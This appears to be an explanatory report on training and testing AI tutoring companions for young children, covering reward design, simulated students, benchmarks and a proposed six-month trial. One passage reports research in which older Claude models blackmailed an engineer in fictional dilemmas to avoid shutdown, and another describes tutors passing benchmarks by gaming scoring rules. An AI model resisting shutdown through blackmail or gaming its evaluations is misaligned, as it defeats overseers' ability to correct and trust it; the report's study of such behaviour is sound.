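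When Macina and colleagues removed the penalties for a smaller model, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, yet the simulated student's gain hardly changed (0.23 against 0.25). The simulated student did about as well whether it had worked out the method or copied it, whereas teenagers in the Turkish trial did worse after copying from plain GPT-4. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward for later success will teach a model not to give away answers, because getting answers may not harm a simulated student the way it harms a real one. The researchers ran each version only once, so the exact figures could change.

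The training also eliminated fading. EDUARDO-27B never asked the student to work independently, because each conversation covered a single problem and stepping back could help only on later ones. That is a serious fault in a companion meant to become unnecessary. A better reward would cover many problems over several weeks and depend on how little help the child needs by the end.

### A reward for a children's companion

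For practice tasks such as fractions, a simple reward could combine three things:

reward = G − 0.2 × T − 0.3 × Q

G is the change in the share of new problems the child solves alone. T is the share of problems on which the companion gave the answer before the child had made two proper attempts, as in the sample specification. Q is the share of problems on which the child gave up.

Suppose three companions each help a group of nine-year-olds for a month. All the numbers in this table are invented.

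| Companion | G | T | Q | Reward | Children's rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells at once | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.18 | 4.8 |
| Never tells | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 2.5 |
| Adapts | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.115 | 4.1 |

The companion that adapts has the highest reward, 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.115. But a company that trained its model on the children's ratings would end up with the one that gives the answer at once. The children's preference is reasonable, since that companion gets them through their homework fastest.

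The weights of 0.2 and 0.3 are judgements about what matters. If the weight on giving up rises to 0.7, the score of the companion that never tells falls to −0.20, below the score of the one that tells at once. A company should publish such weights and check whether its conclusions depend on them.

G is the hardest part to measure, because someone has to test what the child can do without help. A companion could do this by offering a new problem two days later and giving no help until the child has finished. It would have to do this rarely, or the child would feel constantly tested.

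### When a better score doesn't mean a better companion

Simulated students often behave unlike real ones. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared them with middle-school pupils in about 2,000 real maths conversations. When a real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 instructed to act like a student made the same one about 2% of the time, and 19% of the time when given a summary of how that pupil had behaved in the conversation. Nobody could predict every mistake, but these programs also gave too many correct answers and wrote too much. One version averaged eleven words a message, compared with four for real pupils.

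Macina and colleagues avoided some of this by using a weak model as the student and letting it make its own mistakes instead of asking it to act. But those aren't a child's mistakes, and the researchers point out that a language model doesn't have a child's feelings, misconceptions or limited working memory. Their simulated student also never gets tired, cries or asks someone else for the answer, so training with it doesn't teach the tutor to notice when a child needs to stop.

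A tutor can learn to withhold too much. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM 2.0 did this, because it almost never gave away a solution but raised the student's success by only 4.3 points. Their test exaggerated the problem, because it let tutors score well by leaving the answer in view. An earlier LearnLM tutor did help teenagers in the UK trial, but it had human supervisors to limit its questions.

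Public tests of AI tutors have similar limits. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell expert teachers' replies from novices' and used it to score tutors. They found that models good at solving problems weren't necessarily good at teaching. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes a test built from problems for American pupils up to about age 14. It scores tutors on six teaching principles and also tests individual tutoring skills. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators compared pairs of tutors. One educator didn't realise how intimidating the first tutor had been until trying the second, so rating the first alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

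All three approaches judge what the tutor says, and a developer can train a model to say the right sort of thing. Northcutt and colleagues scored tutors' style using several rules, and one rule credited a tutor with interactive questions if at least four of its messages contained a question mark or invited a reply. A toy could pass this rule just by quizzing a child about the crab.

Benchmarks also tend to assume that the student will cooperate. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,490 conversations and scored how far students followed the tutor's lead, from −1 (not at all) to +1. Averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in the benchmark conversations, but were only 0.30 and 0.36 for real university students using two chatbots designed to give hints. The researchers don't think ignoring a hint is always bad, because students may know better than the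 tutor what they need. A four-year-old will ignore a toy's plan far more often, and in pretend play the toy should then follow the child.

No maths reward covers that. A company could reward a toy for the number of ideas a child later comes up with alone, but only real children can provide that number until someone builds a realistic simulation of a four-year-old. Attention is even harder to include in a reward. If a child stops talking to the toy and spends 20 minutes building a garage, the toy has probably worked as intended, but in most records of the conversation it would look as if the child had lost interest.

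### Thirty days with a simulated child

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (June 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues tested six models as AI companions for simulated users in four age groups, from 3–6 to 19–29. Each simulated relationship lasted 30 days, with up to seven exchanges a day, and the experiment covered 12,960 simulated days.

For the youngest group, the model being tested played a companion called Bobo, and GPT-4o played the child. Each day, one program wrote a scene and another adjusted measures of the child's state of mind, such as separation anxiety, by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A summary of earlier days carried over, and a judging program scored the companion's safety from 0 to 4.

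The companions averaged 2.91 with the simulated 3- to 6-year-olds and 3.17 with the 7- to 13-year-olds. They did fairly well at supporting the parents' role, but worse at keeping young children from treating them as an authority on everything (2.24) and at scaffolding for the 7- to 13-year-olds (2.47). These scores suggest where to look for problems in real products.

The claim that safety declines over time is weaker. Shen and colleagues found that by day 30, only 38% to 56% of simulated relationships, depending on the model, had an average score at least as high as on their first day. But every relationship meets that standard on the first day by definition. If scores then varied at random around an unchanging average, roughly half would end up below their first score. Relationships that start with a perfect score can't improve, which could lower the percentage further. Comparing average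 scores in the first and last weeks would be a clearer test.

A simulation like this can show what a companion says after weeks of stored conversations, and it can include situations that would be wrong to create for a real child. It can't show how the companion would change a real child, because the programs generated the simulated child's changes. If Bobo answers every question and the simulated child becomes less curious, the researchers have learned what a language model predicts would happen. A company could reasonably use such a test to reject a bad companion before any child uses it, but it couldn't reasonably advertise a companion as good because it passed.

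### Would restraint learned in maths carry over to play?

A toy trained only on maths tutoring might learn habits that don't suit pretend play. One is asking students to justify their answers, which EDUARDO-27B did in 22% of its tutoring moves, up from 9% before training. If a five-year-old playing submarines says the crab has to take its shoes off before coming in, "Why does it have to take them off?" might be a nice reply once, but not after every new idea. The toy might also learn never to suggest anything, and so fail to offer "Something's knocking" to a child who has run out of ideas.

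Nobody seems to have tested this, but Anthropic has studied how well other kinds of trained behaviour carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

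Training on conversations in which the assistant advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well. It used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples that resembled the test, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

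Neither Kutasov nor Lindsey studied children, and declining to blackmail someone is very different from leaving a child room to add to a story. Still, their findings suggest that training a model on thousands of fraction problems is unlikely to make it a good playmate, and that the training should explain the reasons for restraint and use varied examples, such as block building, spelling, dressing and pretend play.

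A toy can't explain learning theory to a four-year-old in every reply, so some of those reasons would have to go into background documents used in training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

Before any child used the toy, a company could cheaply check whether restraint learned from maths carries over to play. It could train one copy of a model on maths alone, a second on maths with the reasons, and a third on maths, reasons and play. Each copy would then reply to the same 200 moments from recordings of real pretend play. Coders who didn't know which copy had written a reply would record whether it accepted the child's idea, how many new ideas it added and whether it asked a question. If the second copy did nearly as well as the third,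 the restraint would have carried over.

### A trial with real children

Only a trial with children can show whether any of this leaves them more able. The trial could randomly assign families with a four- or five-year-old one of three versions of the same plush toy. One would be silent. Another would talk like an ordinary product, answering fully and joining in eagerly. The third would use the specification and training described here. Comparing the third toy with the silent one would show whether the companion supports the child, and comparing it with the ordinary talking toy would show whether the training was worth the effort.

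The families would keep the toys for six months, because a single good session would prove little. The company would have to keep the same version of the model throughout, so that it was clear which one the trial had tested. Researchers would test the children at the start, after six months, and again three months after the talking toys' speech was turned off. They would test each child without the toy in the room. The testers wouldn't be told which version of the toy the child had, although a five-year-old may well reveal it.

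| What to measure without the toy | How |
|---|---|
| Unaided problem-solving | New puzzles and questions like the one about the moon |
| The child's share of ideas in play | A cardboard box and an adult who adds the same few ideas with every child; coders count who invented what |
| Private speech | Audible talk and muttering during a new puzzle, with a quiet adult present |
| Persistence | How many different things the child tries on a hard puzzle before stopping |
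| Talk with parents | Back-and-forth exchanges at home on a day when the toy is in a cupboard |

No single score is enough to judge whether the training worked. Children who ask for help sooner may have become dependent, or they may have learned when asking is sensible. A fall in audible private speech is just as ambiguous.

For talk with parents, researchers could later add a version that helps the parent instead of the child. *ParaTutor* (2026) describes a system that prompts parents while they tutor their child in maths. Some of its prompts gradually became part of how the parent and child worked together, and that kind of change might last after the device is gone.

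The trial would need a lot of children. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. A difference of that size would be worth three points on an IQ test. The standard formula for comparing two equal groups is:

children per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Three groups would need about 1,170 children in total, so researchers would have to recruit nearly 1,500 if they expected a fifth of the families to drop out. With 14 children per group, the number filmed with Gabbo, they could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

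A null result would also be useful. If two groups of 390 children had the same average score, a gain or loss of more than about 0.14 standard deviations would be unlikely. Testing the children at the start and adjusting for those scores could reduce the number needed to about 250 per group, if first and last scores have a correlation of 0.6.

Testing five outcomes separately would raise the chance of at least one false positive to as much as 23%. The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, probably unaided problem-solving, and use the others to check for benefits or harm elsewhere. If they wanted equally firm conclusions about all five, a simple correction would require about 580 children per group. Either way, the results would apply to four- and five-year-olds, not to a nine-year-old doing homework.

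### Consent, recordings and stopping

Parents would have to agree in writing after hearing that the toy might not help their child and might even do some harm. A four-year-old can't give legal consent but can say no, so the researchers should treat a child who keeps putting the toy in a drawer as having declined. Recordings would also include siblings and visiting friends, whose parents would need to know.

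The talking toys should record only during hours the family has chosen, with a light to show when they are listening. Parents should be able to delete a recording before any researcher hears it. The company shouldn't receive the recordings or use them to train its models. Once the coders have finished, the researchers should delete the audio and keep only the counts. They also need a plan for what to do if a child tells the toy about being hurt, and parents should know about it before they consent.

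The trial should stop for a child after events such as lasting distress when the toy is out of reach, lost sleep, or a refusal to play with anyone else. If any toy gives even one dangerous reply, such as telling a child that a berry is safe to eat, the company should silence every toy running that version until it has fixed the problem. Families should be able to leave at any time without giving a reason.

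An independent committee should also compare the groups partway through. Checking five times at the usual 5% threshold would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. The committee should therefore require strong evidence to stop early because a toy seems to work, and less evidence to stop because it seems to harm children.

After six months, some children would lose a companion they had talked to nearly every day. The researchers should tell them at the start, and again in the final weeks, that the toy will stop talking. They could then remove the electronics and let each child keep the bear.
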